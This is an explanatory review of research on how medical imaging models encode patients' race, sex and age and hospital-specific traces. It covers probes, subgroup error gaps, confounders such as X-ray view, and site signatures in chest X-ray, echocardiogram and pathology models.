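# Auditing deployed models for hidden encoding of sensitive attributes with internal probes

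## What a model encodes, what it uses and what harm follows

Medical image classifiers are neural networks that estimate from a scan whether a patient has a disease. Developers train them on many scans paired with diagnoses, and for chest X-rays they usually supply no other information about the patient. A network that was never given a patient's race, sex or age can still compute intermediate values from which another program can predict all three. These are sensitive attributes, meaning characteristics for which treating patients unequally raises legal or ethical concerns. Auditors find traces of them in nearly every medical model they test, but it is much less clear what to conclude from that.

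Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained a network to detect 14 conditions and then tested how well its internal numbers separated White, Asian and Black patients. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.80. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group scores above a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, showed 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists with over ten years' experience, whose guesses at race were only marginally better than chance. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports race AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.78 for three newer foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that other developers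 reuse for many tasks.

Those figures don't show that the diagnosis is racially biased. Glocker and colleagues got almost the same scores, 0.77 to 0.79, from a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which could not have learned to diagnose anything by race.

### From image to score

A typical image classifier takes in an image as a grid of pixel values. A long stack of layers called the backbone turns the grid into a representation, which is a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the network that Glocker and colleagues used). The prediction layer then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 for a disease. The score is σ(w·z + b), where z is the representation, w the weights, b the constant and σ the function that converts the total into a score. The entries of z are not labelled, so nobody can tell by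 looking at the list which number represents race or heart size.

A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains on the representations of a finished, frozen model to predict an attribute outside the model's task. If the probe beats chance on new patients, the model encodes the attribute.

A probe learns its own weights, so it can recover information that the model's prediction layer does not use. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the prediction layer adds them, while race is encoded in their difference. A probe that learns to subtract them will recover race perfectly. Yet two patients of different races, one with (3, 1) and the other with (1, 3), have the same sum, 4, and so get the same disease score. Glocker and colleagues make this argument with coloured shapes and conclude that a positive probe result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model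 uses an attribute. They compare it to a medical test that catches every case but gives an unknown number of false positives.

### Counting a model's mistakes

Somebody has to choose a decision threshold to turn a model's scores into decisions. The model flags a patient as positive if their score is at or above the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

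The table applies the rates that Glocker and colleagues measured for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to two imaginary groups, each with 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the condition.

| Group | Effusion, flagged | Effusion, missed | No effusion, flagged | No effusion, cleared | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 154 | 46 | 168 | 632 | 77% | 21% |
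| Black | 142 | 58 | 128 | 672 | 71% | 16% |

AUROC was 0.86 for both groups. It measures ranking across all possible thresholds, so it is useful for comparing models but doesn't show well who is missed at the threshold a hospital sets. Here, using one threshold for everyone results in 12 more missed cases and 40 fewer false alarms among the Black patients. Such a difference between patient groups is called a subgroup gap. How much it matters depends on what the clinic does with the flag. Yang and colleagues point out that a miss by a screening tool can delay treatment.

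Chest X-ray models often have an output called "no finding", which marks a scan as clear. A false positive for this output is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy, the opposite of what it means for a disease label. Studies of underdiagnosis usually report the false positive rate for "no finding", so a high rate in those studies means missed disease.

### Three claims that can come apart

An attribute is encoded when a probe can recover it from the model's internal representation. The model uses the attribute when changing that encoding changes the output. Harm is a bad outcome for patients, such as a late diagnosis or a needless treatment, and a fairness audit checks whether some groups bear more of it. A model can encode an attribute without using it, and can use it without causing harm. Much writing on medical AI nevertheless infers that a model that encodes race relies on it and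 therefore treats Black patients worse.

The best documented case is a model that encodes an attribute but makes little use of it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) recovered sex from frozen representations at an AUROC of 0.942. When they subtracted everything about sex that a linear formula could predict and retrained the disease classifier on what was left, its AUROC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.018. How easily a probe could recover an attribute was therefore a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on it. However, the subtraction removes only linear traces, and a more flexible probe still recovered sex at 0.97 afterwards. The result shows that the simple prediction layer they tested relied little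 on sex, but not whether a more flexible classifier using the same representation would rely on it more.

Removing age, by contrast, lowered AUROC by 0.012, so the model had been using it. Age helps because enlarged hearts and fluid in the lungs become more common with age and show on the film, so a sign of age is partly a sign of disease. When Kim and colleagues removed age together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), overall AUROC fell by 0.026, but the gaps between age groups and between the sexes changed by an average of 0.0003, which is indistinguishable from zero.

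That result does not justify using age everywhere. Askari and Golnari erased most of the linear traces of sex, race and age from representations of Stanford X-rays, and underdiagnosis of patients under 40 fell. Before erasure, the rate at which the model called ill patients healthy was 16.7 percentage points higher for them than for the largest age group; afterwards the difference was 5.4 points. With a second foundation model, the difference fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Because they erased all three attributes at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from erasing age. They also counted errors at a threshold, whereas Kim and colleagues compared AUROCs. AUROC can miss a change in errors at a given threshold, so the difference in metrics may explain much of the disagreement.

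Auditors who use probes are most likely to overlook harm that occurs without the model using the sensitive attribute. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) examined a skin-image model that was considerably less sensitive to acne in older patients. Age seemed the likely cause, because the model encoded it strongly and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest of the training set. Brown and colleagues retrained the model many times with more or less age information in its representation, but found no significant correlation between age encoding and fairness (−0.18, with a p-value of 0.07). The p-value is close to the usual cut-off, so the result doesn't rule out a role for age, but it does make age encoding an unlikely main cause. Other possible causes the paper lists are a condition that looks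 different in one group, too few examples of that group, and poorer images or labels.

Poor labels can mislead the audit as well as the model. Suppose radiologists tend to overlook a faint form of pneumonia that is more common in women, and report those scans as clear. A model trained on their reports learns to treat the faint pattern as healthy and misses it in everyone who has it, most of them women. The model doesn't use sex to make this error, so erasing sex from its representation would not help. An auditor who takes the correct answers from the same kind of reports would count each miss as a success. Glocker and colleagues are particularly concerned about systematic misdiagnosis because rebalancing the test set cannot correct it, and someone has to label the images again.

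### When an attribute is evidence and when it is a shortcut

A shortcut is a correlation in the training data that helps a model score well there but is not a sound basis for diagnosis. Age and sex are often a sound basis. Breast cancer is far more common in women and hereditary hair loss in men, and a model that ignored such facts could diagnose less accurately. These facts become shortcuts when a model relies on them too heavily and gives too little weight to signs of a tumour in a man's breast. Brown and colleagues therefore count an attribute's influence as a shortcut when it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. They leave the user to decide how much improvement is considerable, which is a value judgement.

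Some encoding is also unavoidable. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that a representation holding nothing but signs of disease will still give away group membership wherever the disease is more common in one group. Write πₐ for the share of group a that is ill. The group's representations are then a mixture,

p(z | a) = πₐ · p(z | ill) + (1 − πₐ) · p(z | well),

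and the mixture differs between groups when πₐ does, even if ill patients look alike in all of them.

A single finding reveals little about a patient's race. In the Stanford sample of Glocker and colleagues, 41% of scans from White patients and 33% of scans from Black patients show pleural effusion. The yes-or-no output of a perfect effusion detector would therefore separate the two groups with an AUROC of (1 + 0.41 − 0.33)/2, or 0.54. The probes reached 0.78. Other findings would add something, but the gap suggests that the networks encode much more about the patient than the diagnosis requires. Parikh and colleagues found a similar surplus in their own chest X-ray experiments, where altering the representations cut the recoverability of sex from 0.98 to about 0.6 but lowered disease AUROC by only 0.01. They consider the surplus a real risk for shortcuts and advise developers to reduce group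 information without trying to remove it all, because a representation with none forces new errors wherever disease rates differ between groups.

### Two X-ray collections and the race they record

Most of the evidence on race comes from two American hospitals. Of the five public chest X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues compared, only CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR record race. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) contains 377,110 images of 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. In the samples that Glocker and colleagues drew from the two collections, White patients supply 78% of the scans from CheXpert and 77% of those from MIMIC-CXR, while Black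 patients supply 7% and 19%.

Radiologists reread a few hundred CheXpert scans to label them. The rest of the disease labels come from a program that searches the original written reports for 14 observations and marks each as positive, negative or uncertain. Researchers commonly run the same program on the Boston reports. The program can mark many studies as uncertain. For pneumonia, the CheXpert training set has 4,576 positive studies and 15,658 uncertain ones.

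The race labels are even rougher. For the Boston patients, Kim and colleagues took the race field from hospital admission records, kept each patient's most frequent known entry, and grouped the entries into White, Black, Asian and Other. Askari and Golnari note that the CheXpert labels fold Hispanic ethnicity into the race groups. In the tally by Yang and colleagues, *Other* covers 28% of CheXpert images and 20% of MIMIC-CXR images, and many analyses drop that group. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) cites research reporting that medical records are less consistent for some racial categories than for others.

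Apart from clerical errors, race labels raise the question of what race is. *Reading Race* (2021), an early version of the 2022 study that showed networks can recognise race in medical images, describes racial identity as a combination of how others perceive a person and how the person identifies, and notes that geneticists find more variation within races than between them. *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024), a brain-imaging study, also separates race from genetic ancestry, which describes a person's heritage relative to reference populations. Self-reported race is more useful than genetic ancestry for an audit because discrimination follows the social category, as *Reading Race* argues, but it is a poor basis for biological explanation. Kim and colleagues found that the link between race and X-ray findings was largely mediated by other illnesses. Brown and colleagues suggest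 that any use of a socially constructed attribute is likely to be a shortcut, whereas age is objective and often bears on disease.

A race probe's score therefore measures agreement with the race recorded on a hospital form. Random mistakes on the form pull the score towards 0.5, so it understates what the model encodes. Mistakes with a pattern, such as one clinic regularly leaving the field blank, could raise or lower the score.

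## How race, sex and age show up in medical images

Anatomy can explain how sex and age show up in medical images. Breast tissue casts a shadow on a chest X-ray, and hearts differ in size between men and women and change shape with age. Race is harder to explain because radiologists know of no reliable sign of it on a scan, and most had assumed that nobody could identify it from one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can identify a patient's race from medical images.

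### Networks trained to find race

The team used nine image collections. Three hold chest X-rays: CheXpert from Stanford (5% of patients are Black), MIMIC-CXR from Boston (17%) and a private set from Emory University in Atlanta (47%). The others hold chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck. The networks were ordinary image classifiers whose only task was to predict patients' self-reported race.

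The networks' AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on new chest X-rays from the hospital that had supplied the training images, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from the other two hospitals. A network trained on CT scans from a national lung-cancer screening trial scored 0.96 on new patients from the trial, 0.90 at Stanford and 0.87 at Emory. For mammograms, the AUROC was 0.81.

These scores establish what the images contain, but not what a disease model retains, because training for diagnosis may discard whatever doesn't help with diagnosis. Measuring what the model retains requires a probe on a frozen disease model. *Reading Race*, the 2021 version of the study, trained a network to detect findings such as pneumonia on the Boston X-rays, then trained a race probe on its representations. The probe's AUROC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. A probe on a second network, trained to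 recognise individual patients across their X-rays, scored 0.83 to 0.90. The 2022 paper's list of experiments no longer includes either test, so its well-known scores above 0.9 all come from networks trained to detect race.

Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless concluded that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". None of their experiments altered the race information in a diagnostic model to see whether the diagnosis changed. They based this conclusion on earlier reports that such models perform worse for some groups, and they acknowledged that their own work had not established any new disparity. The inference is weak because a model can perform worse for a group without using race.

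Later tests of frozen disease models on Boston and Stanford X-rays have produced lower race AUROCs. Glocker and colleagues got 0.78 to 0.80. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) got only 0.64 in Boston and 0.62 at Stanford. Their network had the same design as the one in *Reading Race*, but they used one frontal X-ray per patient, randomly flipped and rotated the training images, and included Hispanic patients as a fourth group. Any of these choices could have lowered the score, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A race AUROC therefore partly reflects how the auditor selected the images.

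An older result may belong with these. In 2020, Jabbour and colleagues reported a race AUROC of 0.66 on chest X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues treat this as a conflict with their own findings and suggest that mismatched labels between collections lowered the score. But Jabbour and colleagues adjusted only the final layers of a pretrained network, which is closer to using a probe than to training a whole network on race, so a lower score isn't surprising.

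### Body size, disease and bone

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what their networks were detecting. They tested some possible explanations by checking how well a recorded characteristic, such as body-mass index, predicts race without any image, and others by altering the X-rays. The table combines results from the 2022 paper and *Reading Race*.

| What the classifier received | Race AUROC |
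|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-ray with bright areas such as bone dimmed (Black patients) | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray without the lungs | 0.85–0.87 |
| Lungs only | 0.68–0.74 |
| Top-middle ninth of the X-ray only (White patients) | 0.88 |
| Bottom-middle ninth of the X-ray only (White patients) | 0.60 |
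| X-ray shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels | 0.63–0.66 |

All the recorded characteristics together reach only 0.65, while the networks that saw the X-rays exceeded 0.95. Body shape and illness could still contribute more than this gap suggests, because an X-ray shows details of both that the medical record leaves out. Body-mass index doesn't capture how wide a patient's chest is or where the fat lies, and a disease label records that the heart is enlarged but not by how much. The networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 when tested within bands of body-mass index, which is better evidence against body size as the explanation.

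In one experiment, disease seemed to play a larger role. When the team trained a network on Boston X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUROC fell to 0.75. Part of the drop may be due to a smaller training set, because balancing a dataset usually means discarding images.

The signal is spread unevenly over the whole X-ray. Blanking out any one ninth of the image left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. When the network saw only one ninth, it scored 0.87 to 0.88 on the top row, 0.81 to 0.82 on the middle row and 0.60 to 0.75 on the bottom row. Gichoya and colleagues write that a single ninth usually works almost as well as the entire image, but this is true only of the top row. The team tested an existing network on X-rays with parts missing, which were not in its training data, so the low score for lungs alone reflects both lost information and unfamiliar input.

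They also trained networks on filtered images. A low-pass filter keeps coarse patterns, such as the outline of the chest, and a high-pass filter keeps fine ones, such as texture and edges. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the blurring became obvious. Networks trained on high-pass images predicted it well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. The team concluded that removing race from the images is unlikely to work, because the changes needed would also make them useless for diagnosis.

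A 4 × 4 image has only 16 grey pixels but still reveals something about race, which suggests that brightness is part of the signal. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested this by counting how often each shade occurs in an X-ray and discarding where it occurs. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, classifiers could still identify race from these counts. Average brightness is evidently not enough, since Gichoya and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.50 from the average pixel values of different tissues. The mix of shades depends on how much tissue the beam crosses and on the machine's settings, so the counts cannot separate the effects of the patient's body from those of the equipment.

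### Confounders and how staff take the image

The rival explanation is that networks recognise race through confounders, which are differences between racial groups that also show in the image, such as age, illness or the type of imaging machine. A network that detects these differences can predict race from them alone.

When hospitals differ in their racial mix, pooling their images lets a model predict race from the traces each hospital leaves in them. The test set in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,082 of its 1,407 Asian patients from Stanford and 1,567 of its 2,082 Black patients from Boston. A classifier that recognised only the hospital would separate those two groups with an AUROC of 0.76. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore test for race differences within each hospital. Gichoya and colleagues avoided this problem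 by training each X-ray network on a single collection.

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) argued that networks rely on confounders to predict demographics from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained a network on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested it there and at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. For sex, the AUROC was 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For age, the average error was 7.4 years at Stanford and 9.3 years at Cedars-Sinai. For race, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.60 for race on that hospital's own videos.

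Duffy and colleagues conclude that race prediction doesn't generalise well between hospitals, but scores for race started lower than scores for sex and dropped no further. The near-chance scores for race at Cedars-Sinai are better evidence than the drop that these videos reveal little about it.

They then showed how a confounder can inflate the score. They built training sets in which, for example, 80% of White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. The AUROC for race was 0.57 when each group had equal shares of men and women, and it climbed towards 0.84, about what the network achieves for sex, as they made the skew more extreme. Skewing race had little effect on sex prediction, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.83.

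This experiment shows that a network can appear to predict race when it detects only sex, but not that networks normally do this. Such a network predicts race only if sex and race are also correlated in the test set, and on a balanced test set its AUROC would be 0.5. In the real Cedars-Sinai data, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, so even perfect knowledge of sex would separate the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.52.

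Illness is a more plausible confounder. At Cedars-Sinai, chronic kidney disease appeared in 41% of Black patients' records and 25% of White patients', and high blood pressure in 71% and 60%. A simple formula using only such diagnoses separated White from other patients with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the network that analyzed the videos. Recorded illness could explain the whole ultrasound result. It cannot fully explain the chest X-ray result, where the recorded characteristics reached 0.65 and the images over 0.95. Duffy and colleagues caution against extending their finding to other kinds of image.

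Models may also detect race from how staff take an X-ray. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the beam passes from back to front. For a patient too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed, and the beam passes from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. If racial groups differ in how often they get each view, the view is a clue to race. William Lotter examined such factors in a 2024 paper, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. Sutariya and Petersen cite it as showing that technical settings such as the view are major contributors to race recognition, and they discarded side-view X-rays for that reason.

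According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter also used this finding to reduce the difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups, by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view. As an invented example, suppose a model catches 80% of ill patients on bedside X-rays but only 60% on standing ones, and that 70% of ill White patients and 40% of ill Black patients have bedside X-rays. The model then catches 74% of the White patients and 68% of the Black patients. Lowering the threshold for standing X-rays until the model catches 80% there too closes the gap, and the clinic doesn't need to know anyone's race. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms on standing X-rays.

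Gichoya and colleagues had considered image acquisition and thought it insufficient to explain how their networks recognised race. The networks worked at new hospitals, and networks trained on images from a single machine or site still recognised race. They also noted that Boston and Stanford each imaged all patients in the same places and by the same process, "presumably independently of race". Lotter's finding undermines that presumption, because two patients in the same hospital can get different X-ray views. Success at new hospitals doesn't rule out acquisition either, because bedside X-rays look much alike everywhere. The single-machine result is harder to dismiss, because it removes at least the differences between machines.

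In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more recent evidence for acquisition. They trained a network to classify patients as Asian, Black or White from chest X-rays, with about 75% accuracy. They kept the X-rays it labelled White or Asian with over 95% confidence and had a system of language and vision models describe how the two sets differed. The White set had more implanted ports for delivering drugs, breathing tubes at a particular height and large hernias. For the Asian set, seven of the ten highest-ranked differences described normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs.

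Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They didn't match the two sets of images for age or illness, and sicker patients have more tubes. The network also may not have relied on the differences found between the sets. The system describes images in the vocabulary of radiology reports, so it would miss a texture that radiologists have no word for. On a benchmark of 57 known differences, its first answer was right 47% of the time.

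### What foundation models encode

Developers usually pretrain foundation models without diagnostic labels, so any demographic information the models encode doesn't come from learning to diagnose. In *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, Zheng (2024) trained simple classifiers on frozen representations of CT scans and recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.998, age with a typical error of 3.8 years and race with an AUROC of 0.878. Zheng describes the race result as less effective. It is lower than the result for sex, but about as high as the 0.87 and 0.90 that Gichoya and colleagues got at new hospitals from a CT network trained to identify race. The comparison is rough because the patients were different, but it suggests that general pretraining can preserve much of the race information in a CT scan.

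*Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, a 2025 workshop paper, examines how two foundation models, CXR Foundation and BiomedCLIP, represent chest X-rays. Classifiers could reliably infer age, sex, ethnicity and type of insurance from the models' representations of the Boston and Stanford images. Altering or removing the entries that best predicted these attributes barely affected performance on medical tasks, which the researchers took as a sign that simple removal won't work. The paper's poster attributes the failure to redundancy, with demographic information spread across the whole representation, so another probe can still find it after the few most predictive entries are deleted.

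Insurance is the most instructive of the four attributes because it has no anatomical basis. A network can infer it only from characteristics correlated with it, such as age, since Medicare, the American public insurance programme, mainly covers people over 65. Illness and the kind of care a patient receives could also provide clues. A representation could encode race through similar indirect correlations, so a high probe score for race is not evidence of a racial difference in the body.

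Foundation models may also encode more demographic information than ordinary disease models do. Glocker and colleagues analyzed data from 42,884 patients and found that the features a chest X-ray foundation model used to detect disease differed significantly by sex and race, according to a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Sutariya and Petersen add that these differences were more pronounced than in a model trained for diagnosis alone. However, the newest figures for race in X-ray foundation models, 0.68 to 0.78 from Askari and Golnari, are no higher than what Glocker and colleagues found in their disease model. Because the figures come from different models and samples, comparing them cannot establish which kind of model encodes more.

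Cropping is an easy way to reduce the signal before it reaches any model. Sutariya and Petersen trimmed each X-ray to a box around the lungs and retrained their disease model. At Stanford, the race AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.59 and the diagnostic AUROC hardly changed. Blanking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race AUROC further, to 0.57, but also lowered the diagnostic AUROC from 0.74 to 0.70. In Boston, where they had trained the model, neither method changed the race AUROC much. Cropping may therefore have made the race information less consistent between hospitals without removing much of it.

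### The unexplained part of the race signal

Researchers can explain why networks recognise sex and age, and those predictions remain accurate at new hospitals. They can only partly explain how networks predict race from chest X-rays. Illness, body size, view and brightness each carry some information about race, but no combination of recorded characteristics predicts it nearly as well as a network given the image.

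The remaining signal may consist of many small confounders that hospitals record crudely or not at all. It may instead come from average differences in body composition that are too slight for a radiologist to notice but add up over thousands of pixels. The experiment with dimmed bone doesn't exclude this second explanation, because some bone may have remained visible, as Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge. Duffy and colleagues lean towards confounders and warn that leaving race prediction unexplained invites people to treat race as a biological fact.

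None of these studies ran the decisive test, which would match patients on view, exposure, machine, body shape and severity of illness all at once, then train a network to predict race from their images. The closest controlled for one or two factors at a time, and their results range from almost no change in AUROC within bands of body-mass index to a fall to 0.75 when diseases were balanced. An auditor who finds a race AUROC of 0.8 in a diagnostic model therefore cannot yet tell how much of it comes from the patient's body and how much from how the hospital took the image.

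## How hospitals and equipment leave traces that models pick up

The hospital's contribution to the signal is easier to study than the patient's, because researchers usually know where an image came from and sometimes which machine made it. Hospitals use different scanners, put different left and right markers on their X-rays and stain tissue with different chemicals. These differences leave traces of the hospital or its equipment in an image or its representation, called a site signature.

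A site signature becomes a shortcut when hospitals also differ in how often their patients have the disease. If pneumonia is common at one hospital and rare at another, a model can raise its score by recognising the hospital and adjusting its estimate. Recognising the hospital doesn't help the model tell ill patients from healthy ones within a single hospital, and the benefit disappears at a hospital the model has never seen.

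### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the effect on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, since about 80% of its X-rays with a recorded machine type came from portable machines. Different programs extracted the labels from the Mount Sinai and NIH reports, which may also account for some of the difference.

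Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia in the two larger collections but only 20% of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs, should therefore give an AUROC of about (1 + 0.91 − 0.20)/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a ranking on their test images and got 0.861.

They then trained networks on each hospital's X-rays and on both together. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia on new X-rays.

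| Training images | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues pooled the Mount Sinai and NIH test images, the network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931. Within each hospital, it was only about as good as a network trained there alone. Most of its apparent advantage came from comparing ill patients at Mount Sinai with healthy ones at the NIH. Pooling made the internal test a poor guide to performance elsewhere, but it doesn't seem to have made the network worse, since its score in Indiana was the highest of the three networks. That ranking is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

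To isolate the role of disease rates, Zech and colleagues also assembled training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When the rates were 9% and 1%, the internal score rose, but performance in Indiana did not improve. Both versions used images from the same hospitals, so the unequal rates are the likely cause of the gap.

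The signature was easy to find. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. That network was separate from the pneumonia models, so the evidence that those models exploited the signature comes from the experiment with disease rates.

### COVID-19 models and X-ray markers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so a model could get every training label right by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a dataset, with 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Models trained on it did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

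Training on the Valencia X-rays instead didn't solve the problem. The positive and negative Valencia images came from the same region and research team, but from separate collections made at different times. The models again did well on test images from their own dataset and poorly on the other dataset. The same gap appeared with simpler models, and also when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

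DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to find out what the models relied on. They took a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray and swapped the small markers that distinguish left from right. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative source lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, apparently because the two sources positioned patients differently.

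The edits are stronger evidence of shortcuts than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, which can have other causes. They also reveal shortcuts that testing there would miss. If positive patients lie in bed for their X-rays at both the old and the new hospital, a model that recognises bedside X-rays will pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect both sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so either could serve as a shortcut there.

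Later work suggests that careful collection removes some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast alone were enough to predict the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied DeGrave's positive X-rays from Valencia, so a dataset that passes a test for sharpness and contrast may still contain other shortcuts.

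### Stains and scanners in pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory stains, usually with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin, and scans at high magnification. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining chemicals and scanners as sources of variation unrelated to the patient's biology. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, examined how such traces affect models. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, cite that work to support the concern that a prediction may reflect the laboratory's methods instead of the tissue.

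For *Biased data, biased AI*, researchers ran 8,579 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) through two frozen networks of the same design. TCGA is a public collection that many pathology models learn from, and the slides came from more than 140 institutions. Representations from the network trained on ordinary photographs identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and those from the network trained to classify cancers in TCGA did so with over 86%. Institutions contributed different mixes of cancers, so learning to recognise the cancer may itself have helped to identify the institution.

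de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, reduced this overlap by choosing five cancer types and five centres that each supplied several of them. They took ten slides for every available combination and ten small image patches from each slide, 2,000 patches in all. On the representations of ten foundation models, a simple linear probe identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. It was much less accurate for the type of cancer. For Phikon-v2, one of the ten, the figures were 99% for the centre and 83% for the cancer.

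The centre figures may be somewhat inflated. De Jong and colleagues describe an ordinary split of the patches into five parts for training and testing, but don't say whether patches from the same slide stayed together. If those patches were separated, the probe could score partly by recognising individual slides. This would be easy, since Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, identified which of nine slides from the same hospital a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy.

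### Does the hospital outweigh the tissue?

A probe can find the hospital and the disease in the same representation, so its score doesn't show which of them dominates. de Jong and colleagues therefore looked at which patches lie close together. For every patch they found the 50 others with the most similar representations, then calculated

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

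with both counts summed over all patches. They called the ratio the robustness index. It was above 1 for only one model, Virchow2, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest value of the ten, at 0.74.

A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts on both sides of the ratio, which pulls R towards 1. In June 2026, Jonah Kömen and colleagues published a revised index in *Nature Communications* that leaves such neighbours out. It counts SO neighbours, which have the same biology but come from another centre, and OS neighbours, which have other biology but come from the same centre:

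RI = SO / (SO + OS).

RI runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5, neighbours that share only the cancer type are as common as those that share only the centre. Suppose that of a patch's 50 neighbours, 30 share both its cancer type and its centre, 6 share only the cancer type, 12 share only the centre and 2 share neither. The older ratio divides the 36 neighbours that share the cancer type by the 42 that share the centre, giving 0.86, which looks nearly balanced. RI is 6/18, or 0.33, because it counts only the neighbours that share one attribute but not the other, and twice as many of those share the centre.

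Kömen and colleagues applied the index to 20 foundation models in the PathoROB benchmark, using about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the project, the hospital could be predicted from the models' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy, and every model had some weakness. One classifier labelled a malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

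In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) list index values from 0.019 for Phikon-v2 to 0.836 for their own model on Camelyon, the part of the benchmark that contains lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients. At 0.019, almost every neighbour that shares only one of the two characteristics shares the hospital. Li and colleagues work for Caris Life Sciences, a diagnostics company.

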